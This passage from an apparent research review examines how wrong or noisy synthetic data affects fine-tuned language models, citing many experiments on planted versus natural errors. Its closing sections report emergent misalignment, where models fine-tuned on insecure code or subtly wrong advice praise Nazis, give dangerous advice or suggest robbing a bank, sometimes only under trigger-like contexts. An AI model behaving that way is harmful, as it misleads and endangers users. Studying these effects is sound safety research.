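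The model reportedly did worse after training on the corrupted version of Super-Natural Instructions than on the original. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from multiple-choice tests, because the scores measured how similar the model's responses were to reference answers. A long response with one false number can still be very similar to a correct one.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tests the effects of wrong outputs and badly written questions separately. The researchers corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the samples for three tasks and fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B. On judging whether a review was positive, Qwen2 scored 94.4% after training on clean data. Its score fell to 57.7% when 40% of the labels were wrong, but was still 94.2% when 40% of the reviews had typing errors. This fits the standard fine-tuning loss, which is calculated only on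 the answer, not the question.

The size of the effect is less certain. When the researchers trained Llama 2 on data containing random wrong answers to questions about a passage, its score fell from 85.7 to 79.0 at 20% corruption and 52.2 at 30%, but was 73.9 at 40%. The extra corruption is unlikely to have raised the score, so much of the variation probably comes from chance in training.

With reasoning data, the decline is steadier. Misra and colleagues tested 361 training configurations and found that the share of GSM8K problems the student solved within two attempts fell from 43.6% with clean data to 13.8% with fully corrupted data.

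### Scattered errors and consistent ones

All these experiments are open to the objection that their errors differ from the ones generators make. Generators misread the same phrase in the same way many times, and their miscalculations are often close to the right value, whereas the corrupted data contained randomly replaced digits or arguments for an arbitrary wrong option. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared mistakes in mathematical solutions by turning each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Mistakes by language models formed tighter clusters than mistakes by people, which suggests that models repeat certain faults, though part of the clustering may reflect models' more uniform wording.

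If natural errors are more consistent with each other than injected ones, experiments that inject errors at random should underestimate the harm. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2022 result by Zhu and others in which BERT, an older language model, performed well despite artificial label errors but did substantially worse with realistic ones.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random and systematic label errors on a current dataset. Their student model, Laya, chooses among named options, such as the department that should handle a customer's message, and does not write text. Qwen3.8-27B wrote the 2,818 training samples. When trained without corrupted labels, Laya answered 86.9% of the test items correctly. The researchers then replaced some training labels with either a random wrong option or the option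 that models trained without corrupted labels most often confused with the right one.

| Replaced labels | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10%, random | 0.2 points |
| 20%, random | 3.4 points |
| 40%, random | 8.7 points |
| 20%, most confusable option | 7.4 points |

At the same rate of 20%, the confusable errors lowered performance more than twice as much as the random ones, though each result comes from a single run. Unlike the random errors, the confusable ones are both consistent with one another and plausible. A run with one fixed but implausible wrong option would have shown which difference matters more.

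To estimate the natural error rate, Khan and Misri had a model from another family label the test items. It disagreed with the stored label on 3.5% of them, and in 16 of 33 disagreements about a choice it picked the confusable option. Chance could explain much of that share, because some questions had only three options, and on those a random wrong choice would have matched half the time. At an error rate of 3.5%, their results imply a loss of about 0.1 points if the errors are random and 1.3 points if they are confusable. The second figure is more relevant for errors that a generator repeats.

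An extreme case of agreement is a single false fact stated repeatedly. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, continued the training of eight models on documents, rather than through SFT, and included 1,000 statements of each false fact, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When the researchers directly compared the probabilities of the two capitals, the false one had the higher probability in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

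The models used the false facts much less consistently. In a guessing game that depended on their yes-or-no answers about capitals, training on false statements raised the share of games that ended with the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. On MMLU, a general benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.3 points lower after this training than after matched training on true statements, a difference well within chance. Both scores were about 4 points below the original model's, so the loss came mostly from the extra training. Without the truthful comparison, the researchers could have blamed it on the falsehoods.

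### When the injected errors match the student's own

If the mismatch between injected and natural errors is the only problem, copying natural errors more closely should solve it. Wu and colleagues tried this when they planted mistakes followed by corrections in multiplication and Sudoku solutions. For multiplication, they studied the errors that models made and wrote a program to imitate those errors. In 70% of the cases they examined for the Qwen model, the program had more than a 15% chance of producing the model's exact wrong step.

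The training still improved accuracy only a little. It added less than 5 points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it added roughly 10 points for the Qwen and Llama models and nothing for Gemma. The students still corrected planted errors far more often than natural ones.

Wu and colleagues considered whether the gap between planted and natural errors arises because checking a multiplication step is as hard as doing it. They included Sudoku because checking a move against the rules is much easier than finding the right one, but the gap appeared there too. Their preferred explanation is that natural errors depend on context. The program planted errors at random steps, including ones the student would have got right, whereas the student's own errors occur where its calculation fails.

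Prompting a language model for mistakes did not imitate natural errors any better. In early trials, the models often wrote that they were making an error, or made one that looked unnatural. Cho's false explanations came from a similar request, and they include the claim that humans live on the Sun, which a model prompted for correct answers would be unlikely to write. The collapse at 100% therefore came from a kind of data that ordinary augmentation is unlikely to produce.

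Planted errors and a generator's own errors also affect the training loss differently. A planted token to which the student assigns a very low probability adds a lot to the loss and causes a large update against what the student has learned. A mistake the student already tends to make adds little to the loss, so training on it changes the student very little but reinforces the mistake. A planted error can therefore do more immediate damage than one of the generator's own and still be easier to undo. For this reason, no single correction factor can convert results measured with planted errors into a forecast for a generator's own errors.

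## Experiments with models' own wrong solutions

Developers who use rejection sampling accumulate many rejected solutions, which contain natural errors that planted ones do not reproduce. Several teams have tested how such solutions affect a student model by removing suspected errors from a dataset, putting rejected solutions back in or, in a few cases, training on rejected solutions alone. The harm was often much smaller than the experiments with planted errors would suggest, and sometimes too small to detect.

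### Removing suspected errors

For OpenMathInstruct-2, Toshniwal and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning improves when solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps are removed. They took 128,000 solutions to 6,500 MATH problems, all written by Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and all with the correct final answer. They used a judging model or a reward model to remove those with suspicious reasoning, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the rest. They repeated the test with solutions written by the 8B model itself. The table gives the fine-tuned model's accuracy on 1,000 held-out MATH problems.

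| Filter | Solutions kept, 405B generator | Accuracy | Solutions kept, 8B generator | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128,000 | 43.6% | 128,000 | 29.8% |
| Judging model, first prompt | 113,000 | 43.6% | 70,000 | 30.3% |
| Judging model, second prompt | 116,000 | 43.0% | 72,000 | 29.3% |
| Reward model, helpfulness score | 118,000 | 43.8% | 42,000 | 28.1% |
| Reward model, correctness score | 120,000 | 43.1% | 49,000 | 30.5% |

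No filter made a clear difference, but the test was weak with the strong generator. The filters removed 6% to 12% of the solutions, and only about 60% of the 20 removed solutions the team read had wrong reasoning. At that rate, even the strictest filter removed flawed solutions making up only about 7% of the dataset, plus sound ones making up about 5%. The unfiltered score was also uncertain by 1.7 points either way, so a one-point improvement would have gone unnoticed.

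The results for the weak generator are more informative, although each comes from a single run. The filters removed 45% to 67% of its solutions, and the student did about as well when trained on the remainder as when trained on the full set. Either the student learned nothing from the discarded solutions, or the harm from their errors cancelled the benefit of more data.

The student scored 30.1% after training on the 8B model's solutions and 37.9% after training on the 405B model's, with the same number of solutions to each question. Toshniwal and colleagues suspect that hidden reasoning errors explain the gap. If they are right, an accurate filter should have closed part of it. The filters did not, perhaps because they were too inaccurate or because the gap has another cause.

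In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests while designing the third version of OpenThoughts. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 63,200 answers to mathematics questions, and each filter selected from these to make a training set of 31,600. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged 64.8% on three mathematics benchmarks after training on a random half of the answers. When a GPT model chose the answers by checking them, the average was 61.4%, a drop probably too large to be chance alone. Training on all 63,200 answers gave 65.6%.

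None of the filters for mathematics beat random selection. For science questions, the best filter kept the longest answers. For code, the best was a small classifier trained to distinguish DeepSeek-R1's answers from those of the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Neither filter checks whether an answer is correct, and neither clearly beat training on everything. The team therefore built the final dataset of 1.2 million samples without filtering the answers.

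Chan and colleagues found the same with database queries. They had Llama 3.1 70B write queries for the questions in Spider, a dataset of questions about 200 databases, and trained Llama 2 7B on them. Keeping only queries that matched the known answers did not significantly improve accuracy, whether the filtered dataset was the same size as the unfiltered one or smaller. The number of samples mattered far more. With 1,000 seed questions and no check, accuracy rose from 45.6% with 1,000 samples to 65.5% with 50,000.

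### The hard questions that filters discard

Chan and colleagues suggest that their result may arise because the student learns something useful from a stronger model's wrong answers, or because the filter reduces the variety of the questions. Their generator failed to answer 10% of the questions correctly, so the filter removed those questions altogether.

*Hint Tuning* (2026) describes the same problem with reasoning traces. A student trained on all 1,000 traces scored 50.0% on the AIME 2025 math competition and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, while a student trained only on the 421 traces with correct answers scored 43.3% and 33.3%. The answer check had mostly removed long traces on difficult problems, but the full set was also more than twice as large. Each competition has 30 problems, so the AIME scores differ by two problems.

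Toshniwal and colleagues saw a larger effect when they tightened a majority vote. For newly written questions, they took the most common of 32 answers as correct, then tried dropping questions on which too few attempts agreed:

| Votes required out of 32 | Samples left | Student's accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 381,000 | 50.1% |
| 8 | 339,000 | 49.2% |
| 16 | 254,000 | 44.4% |
| 24 | 160,000 | 42.0% |

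The student scored eight points lower with the stricter vote, even though the remaining answers should be more reliable. Part of the loss must come from having less data, but the team did not compare sets of equal size. A strict vote also removes questions that are hard for the generator, and these seem to be especially valuable. When Guha and colleagues selected questions for difficulty, or for the length of a model's responses, scores were about 4% higher in mathematics and 6% higher in code than with random selection.

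An answer filter therefore leaves fewer hard questions as well as fewer wrong solutions. If the student's score does not change, the errors may have been harmless, or the loss of hard questions may have offset the benefit of removing the errors.

### Putting wrong solutions back

Toshniwal and colleagues also added solutions they knew to be bad, to avoid relying on imperfect filters. In one series, they used solutions by the 405B model that had failed the answer check. In the other, they shuffled correct solutions so that they were paired with the wrong questions. The bad solutions made up 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of datasets of different sizes.

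With at least 256,000 samples, the student lost little or no accuracy when 20% of the solutions were bad, whichever kind they were. It still did well when 40% of the solutions were shuffled. The team does not claim the same for the model's own errors, and plots the results for the higher shares without giving exact scores.

The shuffled solutions may do less harm because they scatter over many unrelated answers, whereas the generator may repeat the same natural error. Natural errors also come from a narrower range of questions. The 405B model made too few mistakes on the MATH training problems to fill a dataset of a million samples.

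When the share of wrong solutions is high, much of the data would therefore be repeated attempts at questions the generator often got wrong. In a separate test, Toshniwal and colleagues kept the total number of solutions the same but used 1,000 different questions instead of 6,500, and accuracy fell by about ten points. Some of the damage from a large share of wrong solutions may come from having fewer different questions.

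### Training only on wrong solutions

*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports a more extreme test, in which training on 50 solutions that all had wrong final answers improved a base model's reasoning about as much as training on 50 correct ones. With so few samples, the model can hardly have learned much mathematics from either set.

*Shape of Thought* reports the test on larger datasets. Its researchers had Gemma-2-27B-IT write 64 solutions to each training problem. Where a problem had both, they picked one solution with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer. They trained small base models separately on the right solutions, the wrong solutions and, where the dataset had them, human-written solutions. Besides MATH and GSM8K, they used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target.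 The "before training" column gives each model's score with four worked examples in the prompt.

| Test and student | Before training | Human-written | Generated, wrong answer | Generated, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 19% | 23% | 22% |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 25% | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 39% | 59% | 58% |
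| Countdown, Gemma-2-2B | 6% | – | 16% | 36% |
| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | – | 21% | 38% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9% | – | 18% | 34% |

On MATH and GSM8K, generated solutions with wrong answers were better training data than correct solutions written by people. The advantage on MATH is fragile, because the table shows each student's best score at any point in training. Llama's average score on MATH was higher with the human-written solutions (17%) than with the wrong ones (15%). The larger gains on GSM8K come from only 594 samples of each kind.

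Beating human-written solutions is also weak evidence about how much errors hurt training, since the two sets differ in style as well as correctness. The last two columns are a fairer comparison because the same generator wrote both sets of solutions. Accuracies are nearly equal on GSM8K and mixed on MATH, but on Countdown, the students trained on wrong solutions reached only about half the accuracy of the others.

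A Countdown solution can rarely be partly right. In one puzzle, the target is 57 and the numbers are 50, 42, 63 and 86. The correct solution is (86 − 50) + 63 − 42, but the training set includes the wrong solution 86 − 42 + 50 − 63 = 31. A student can learn from it to use every number once, but not how to reach the target.

The largest of these experiments, with 48,000 solutions, is in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3-4B attempted 3,000 competition-style problems 16 times each, and got 22,222 solutions right and 25,778 wrong. The team then trained separate students on the right and wrong solutions. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

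| Student | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

Including further runs with a different loss function, the students trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the other students' accuracy. That accuracy includes what the students could do before training, and their improvement from training was 94.7% of the other students' improvement. Llama, the only student from a different model family than the generator, did worst, with 79% of the improvement in the runs shown here.

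The results were similar when Yu and colleagues trained on science questions or used Gemma 3 12B as the generator. Correctness mattered slightly more when Qwen3-4B wrote long traces in its thinking mode. The 4B student then scored 46.5% when trained on right answers and 44.4% when trained on wrong ones.

The team did not match the correct and wrong solutions by question, and the wrong ones come disproportionately from harder questions, which may have offset some of the harm from their errors. Some of the "wrong" solutions may also be right, as Zhu and Kang found in another collection of answers by a Qwen model.

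### Sound steps in a wrong solution

One explanation is that a solution with a wrong answer is mostly right. In a problem from *Shape of Thought*, a student must choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. A student who takes both mathematics courses has three choices for the fourth course. A student who takes only algebra can choose two courses from history, art and Latin in three ways, and so can a student who takes only geometry, so the total is 9.

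One of Gemma's solutions divided the problem into these cases but counted six ways instead of three in each of the second and third, which gave 15. Another solution counted the first case three times and reached 9 by luck. An answer check rejects the first solution, which has the better method, and keeps the second.

The researchers read ten of Gemma's solutions with wrong answers and ten with right answers. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of those with right answers had faulty reasoning, so four in ten of each kind were seriously flawed. Twenty solutions are too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that the two training sets differed less than their labels imply.

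A further experiment tested the explanation directly. The researchers asked Gemma for completely flawed solutions and mixed these with ordinary correct ones. In one flawed solution, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the question is how many lemons make 4 gallons. The answer is 3, but the solution multiplies by the square root of 24, later divides by a cube root, and arrives at 9.26. Gemma-2-2B then scored as follows on MATH:

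| Training solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Generated, right answer | 23% |
| Generated, natural wrong answer | 19% |
| 25% completely flawed | 18% |
| 50% completely flawed | 14% |
| 75% completely flawed | 12% |
| 100% completely flawed | 8% |

Every solution in the second and last rows has a wrong final answer, but the scores differ by 11 points. The student trained entirely on flawed solutions did worse than the untrained model, which scored 12% without examples in its prompt. Since the generator and the student stayed the same throughout, the difference must come from the reasoning in the solutions. This is the best evidence that natural errors do less harm because the steps around them are sound.

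### Closeness to the student's own writing

The researchers behind *Shape of Thought* also propose that generated solutions are easier to learn from because they resemble what the student would write itself. A common measure of this resemblance is perplexity. For a response of $n$ tokens with loss $L$, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/n}$$

At the start of training, the student model, Gemma-2-2B, had an average loss of 0.86 per token on the human-written MATH solutions and about 0.57 on the generated ones, whether right or wrong. A lower loss means that the model already predicts the text better.

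To test the idea, the researchers had Gemma-2-27B-IT reword the human solutions without changing their content. Gemma-2-2B scored 20% after training on the reworded solutions, compared with 17% after training on the originals. The larger Gemma-2-9B scored 37%, compared with 30% for the originals, and this was its highest score with any of the training sets.

It is less clear that closeness caused these gains. Rewording lowered the perplexity only from 3.996 to 3.873, a drop of about 0.03 in loss per token. In the printed example, the reworded solution also explains the steps more fully and ends with a fixed phrase that announces the final answer. That phrase could help a student whose score depends on giving a readable answer.

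*Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Ren, Chen and Liu, 2025) comes closer to separating style from correctness. The researchers had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer the same questions in several styles. These models saw the known answers and had up to three attempts to get each question right. The researchers then trained three student models, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, on up to 1,000 answers in each style.

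For Qwen2.5-7B, answer style changed accuracy by less than 2% on GSM8K and the algebra problems in MATH. It mattered more on a task that involves calling software tools, where the same model scored 45.7% with the best style and 33.9% with the worst. Low perplexity was not a reliable sign of the best style. For Mistral 7B on GSM8K, step-by-step answers had a perplexity of 2.09 and led to 62.7% accuracy, while Claude's direct answers had a lower perplexity, 1.96, but led to 59.2% accuracy.

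Ren and colleagues got better predictions by showing the student one of its own answers before measuring the perplexity. Choosing the style with this measure raised average accuracy across all tasks from 62.97% to 64.19%, so closeness seems to have a real but modest effect.

Closeness also cannot make up for bad reasoning. The completely flawed solutions had a starting loss of 0.59, almost the same as the correct ones, yet they led to 8% accuracy, compared with 23% for the correct ones. Closeness may help explain why generated solutions with wrong answers beat human-written ones, but not why they do nearly as well as generated solutions with right answers, since both are about equally close.

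### Learning how to work

Yu and colleagues argue that training on long solutions mainly teaches a student to break a problem down and keep reasoning until it has an answer. The student can already do most of the mathematics, so a few false statements do little damage. In one of their examples, the problem is to multiply 8/4, 12/8, 16/12 and so on, up to 2008/2004. Almost everything cancels, leaving 2008/4 = 502. A wrong solution uses the pattern and cancels the terms correctly, but starts and ends the product one term late, which gives 503/2.

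The team tested this account by giving students the questions they had trained on. A student that trained only on wrong answers and memorised them should do badly. But Qwen3-4B-Base, which had solved 13.1% of these questions before training, solved 34.6% after training only on wrong solutions to them. The student trained on right solutions solved 36.4%.

The student did more than copy its training data. This is less surprising given that it saw an average of more than eight wrong solutions per question. If these ended in different numbers, no single wrong answer would have dominated. The team does not report how often the wrong answers agreed, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a generator repeats one mistake.

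In a second test, Yu and colleagues chose questions that the student could already answer correctly at least seven times out of eight, which gave them 444 questions for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base. Training on many solutions to these easy questions improved the students' scores almost as much as training on solutions to 3,000 random questions. The students could have learned few new facts from problems they could already solve, so most of the gain must have come from a better way of working. This supports the team's account of what students learn, but it does not test the effect of errors.

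### Why planted errors did more harm

When only a small share of the data is wrong, the two kinds of experiment give largely similar results. In Cho's experiment, making 25% of the samples false lowered LLaMA 2's average score by only about one point, and Toshniwal and colleagues found little or no loss with 20% wrong solutions. The results conflict when all the samples are wrong. LLaMA 2 scored below chance on MMLU after training on false explanations, while Yu and colleagues' student models kept nearly all of their improvement.

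Part of the conflict disappears if one counts wrong steps instead of wrong solutions. Let $w$ be the share of solutions with a wrong answer, $b_w$ the share of bad steps in those solutions, and $b_r$ the share of bad steps in solutions with a right answer. If all solutions are equally long, the share of bad steps in the dataset is

$$b = w\,b_w + (1-w)\,b_r$$

Suppose that 15% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers are bad, compared with 5% in solutions with right answers. Then 5% of the steps are bad in a dataset of only right answers, 7% in one with 20% wrong answers, and 15% in one with only wrong answers. Every solution in the last dataset would fail an answer check, but 85% of the steps would still be sound examples of reasoning. The reasoning in Cho's false samples supported a wrong option from beginning to end, so their share of bad steps was much closer to 100%.

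The 15% is only an illustration, and the true share will be higher on difficult material. In Hard2Verify, annotators marked 42% of the steps in leading models' solutions as wrong. Students may therefore tolerate natural errors less well on such problems. Yu and colleagues also note that many of their wrong solutions were nearly correct, and they limit their conclusion to isolated mistakes.

The student's prior knowledge also matters. Havrilla and Iyer's small model had to learn its calculation method from the training data, and it failed when too many errors carried through the solutions. Yu and colleagues' students had already trained on a lot of mathematics. Similarly, in the *Shape of Thought* experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B could already solve 53% of the MATH test problems, and neither right nor wrong solutions from Gemma improved it. On Countdown, the same model could solve almost nothing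 without examples, and right solutions helped it much more than wrong ones.

The effect of dataset size depends on whether wrong solutions replace correct ones or are added to them. Toshniwal and colleagues replaced correct solutions with wrong ones, and they claim tolerance to errors only for large datasets. A dataset of 256,000 solutions with 20% wrong still contains about 205,000 correct ones, so the student misses little, but in a small dataset each lost correct solution matters more. Yu and colleagues added wrong solutions to the correct ones they had, and found that the wrong solutions helped most when data was scarce.

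When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 512 correct solutions, it averaged 20.4% on the five benchmarks. Adding 2,560 wrong solutions raised the average to 26.4%, but the benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew. The model also trained six times as long on the larger mixture, because every run made 15 passes through its data. A comparison with 2,560 additional correct solutions would have shown whether wrong solutions helped less than correct ones.

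Experiments with filters may also understate the harm of natural errors, because the filters discard hard questions along with them.

### Where correctness still matters

The clearest case among these experiments is Countdown, where the three students scored 16 to 20 points lower when trained on wrong solutions than on right ones, although the wrong solutions followed the rules of the puzzle. Other tasks with an exact target may behave similarly. On MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, students scored higher when trained on programs that passed all their tests than on programs that failed some, by 3 points for Gemma-2-2B, 6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 2 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each difference is uncertain because there were only 200 test problems and 354 training samples of each kind, but all three favor the programs that passed.

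Solutions with correct final answers can still do damage, as Lee and colleagues' answer-conditioned solutions did. A developer who has to choose may do better with a genuine attempt that makes a mistake near the end than with a solution that states the right answer before deriving it.

Factual advice is riskier still, because a false claim may be the whole response, with no sound steps around it. In the science experiment by Yu and colleagues, students did about equally well on general benchmarks whether they were trained on right or wrong solutions, but those benchmarks do not test whether a student repeats a particular false statement from its training data.

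## Harms that answer accuracy does not show

Tests that score only final answers miss two problems. A student's final answers can become more accurate while its written reasoning becomes less accurate. A student can also keep its benchmark scores but start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to its training data.

### Better answers with worse steps

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked the individual steps a student writes after distillation on medical questions. The generator, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote two worked solutions to each of the 10,178 training questions in MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions based on the US medical licensing exam. The researchers kept only solutions that ended in the correct option and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them. They then compared the student with the original Qwen3-8B on 1,273 test questions.

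| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, one solution per question | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Correct answers, majority vote among 64 solutions | 74.7% | 84.1% |
| Steps judged wrong | 30.6% | 50.3% |

After training, half of the steps in the student model's solutions contained an error, even though the training had worked by the usual measures and the model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely than before. In one solution, the model confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it, but still chose the correct option.

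On the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training, the share of wrong steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%, so harder questions do not explain the increase. The number of wrong steps per solution rose less steeply, from about 1.8 to 2.3, because the student wrote fewer steps after training. An answer check would have accepted all of these solutions, so a developer who used this student to generate the next set of training data would pass its errors on.

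The two measures can diverge because a small shift can change the result of a vote among four options. Training turned 159 wrong votes into correct ones and 40 correct votes into wrong ones. In 123 of the 159, the correct option had already been the runner-up, so the student only had to choose it a little more often. It could do that without any medical claim in the solution being true.

### How the steps were judged

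The main judge was the language model Kimi-K2.6. It received the question, the options, the correct answer and one step at a time, with instructions to ignore tone and confidence. It labelled each step correct, wrong or uncertain, and the error rates exclude the uncertain steps. One false claim makes a whole step wrong, so a rate of 50.3% does not mean that half of the student's medical claims were false.

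Style could still have influenced the judge, since the original model tended to write numbered lists and the student wrote smoother prose. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 500 questions by rewriting the lists as prose and the prose as lists. The student's steps still had a higher error rate, by 18.6 points on average. Most of the gap also remained when the correct answer was hidden from the judge, with error rates of 28.8% before training and 46.2% after.

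Hiding the answer from the judge did change one finding. When the judge could see the answer, the steps that weigh up possible diagnoses seemed to have deteriorated most, with their error rate rising from 31.1% to 61.8%. When the answer was hidden, the rate rose only from 33.2% to 43.3%, which could be due to chance. A judge that knows the diagnosis may mark a reasonable hypothesis as an error because it turned out to be wrong.

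Two clinical experts also labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. One found that the error rate rose from 22.8% to 35.8%, and the other found a rise from 23.7% to 36.6%. They agreed on 81.6% of the steps. Two smaller judging models found gaps of 8 to 14 points, but gave no verdict on more than half of the steps. The evidence for an increase is therefore strong, but the size of the increase depends on the judge.

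### Where the extra errors come from

When DeepSeek-V3.2 answered the test questions itself, the judge marked 17.3% of its steps as wrong, compared with 50.3% of the student's, so the student did not simply copy the generator's mistakes. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the student learned to write like an expert without the knowledge to get each claim right. This explanation fits the finding that models trained on unfamiliar facts make more false statements. It also means that a dataset without errors might still have caused some of the harm.

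Answer-conditioned solutions made the problem worse, though they were only 4.3% of the training data. On a subset of 500 questions, leaving them out of training reduced the average rise in the error rate from 16.0 points to 11.8. But they can't be the main cause, because a weaker generator, Qwen3-14B, needed the answer for 11.0% of its solutions, yet its student had a lower error rate, 41.1%.

The effect also depends on the student and the subject. On MedQA, the share of wrong steps rose from 31.5% to 37.9% for Qwen3-14B, from 22.8% to 30.6% for Qwen3-32B and from 31.2% to 45.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. It fell from 56.5% to 49.1% for Mistral-7B, which answered fewer than half of the questions correctly before training and had more to learn. The share rose only from 6.7% to 11.3% on GSM8K's school word problems and fell slightly, from 9.2% to 8.6%, on ARC-Challenge's school science questions. Wrong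 steps are less likely to lead to the correct answer in a school problem than in a medical question, where a solution can choose the correct option for the wrong reasons.

Many more of the student's steps were wrong, but the student used cautious wording about as often as the original model did, so a reader would have little chance of noticing the change.

### Emergent misalignment

Wrong training data can also affect how a model behaves on subjects the data does not cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose solutions contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broadly harmful or dishonest behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow data. They usually measure it by asking the model open questions,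 such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and having a judging model count the harmful answers.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with wrong advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including mathematics, health and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct response, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. GPT-4o became misaligned after fine-tuning on either kind of wrong response in any of the eight subjects, but not after fine-tuning on correct responses. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank. Subtly wrong responses caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

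The researchers looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", is most active on text such as quotations from morally questionable characters. It became more active after training on wrong responses. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give harmful answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made their answers less harmful.

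This suggests how fine-tuning a model on wrong answers about cars could lead it to give advice about bank robbery. The model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of characters, including some who give bad advice. Making such a character more prominent lowers the loss during fine-tuning because it makes the wrong answers more probable, but it also makes the character's other habits more likely to appear.

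In a related study, *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues examined directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. They found that fine-tuning on invalid solutions to mathematics problems increased a model's tendency towards "evil" behaviour, although a wrong calculation is not harmful in itself.

### How much wrong data it takes

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 samples about code, finance, health or law, in which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the responses were wrong. They conclude that performance and safety can deteriorate sharply once more than 10% to 25% of the data is wrong, but their results do not support such a low threshold for safety. The table gives the share of answers to unrelated questions that a judging model rated as evil.

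| Wrong share of training data | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 25% or 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 29.7% | 46.5% |

The models trained on code gave no evil answers at any share of wrong data. The published figures for health are identical to those for finance, probably because of a copying mistake, so they add no evidence. The text also describes the effects of 10% to 25% wrong data inconsistently, as insignificant in one place and as a steep drop in both competence and safety in another.

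The answers within each subject give only slightly more support for the threshold. With 10% wrong data, the judge rated no finance or health answers as poor or dangerous, but the number of finance answers rated excellent fell from 89 to 16 out of 100. The wrong data may not have caused this fall, because Ouyang and colleagues compared their models with the original GPT-4o, not with a version fine-tuned only on correct responses. The fine-tuning itself could have made the answers shorter or plainer.

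Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong health advice caused misalignment at a lower share, 25% of the samples, while insecure code did so only at 75%. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, when the model's answers still looked harmless. Part of the disagreement may come from how the models were tested. Ouyang and colleagues always took the most probable token, which hides harmful answers that appear only occasionally when tokens are sampled at random.

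Whether a test finds harmful answers can also depend on its wording. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. On the standard questions, the model gave almost no harmful answers, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time.

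In another experiment, the same team used recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient whenever the dish contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to a message from someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the message mentioned a fishing trip. Its accuracy on a standard test of truthfulness did not change. Natural errors also tend to cluster in certain topics, so a general test could likewise miss any effect they have.

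The share of wrong data is only one of several influences on misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one 5% selection of a harmful dataset led to misalignment rates of up to 60%, while another selection of the same size led to only 20%. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes large drops in misalignment when researchers changed the format of the data but not its content. A threshold measured on one dataset may therefore be far off for another.

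### Wrong answers that the model does not believe

The wrong answers in most of these experiments could hurt someone who followed them. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (*Knowingly Wrong*, 2026) tested false but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They asked a model for wrong answers, then had it rewrite each one three times to make it more wrong. GPT-4.1-mini rated all the versions, and the team sorted them into five levels.

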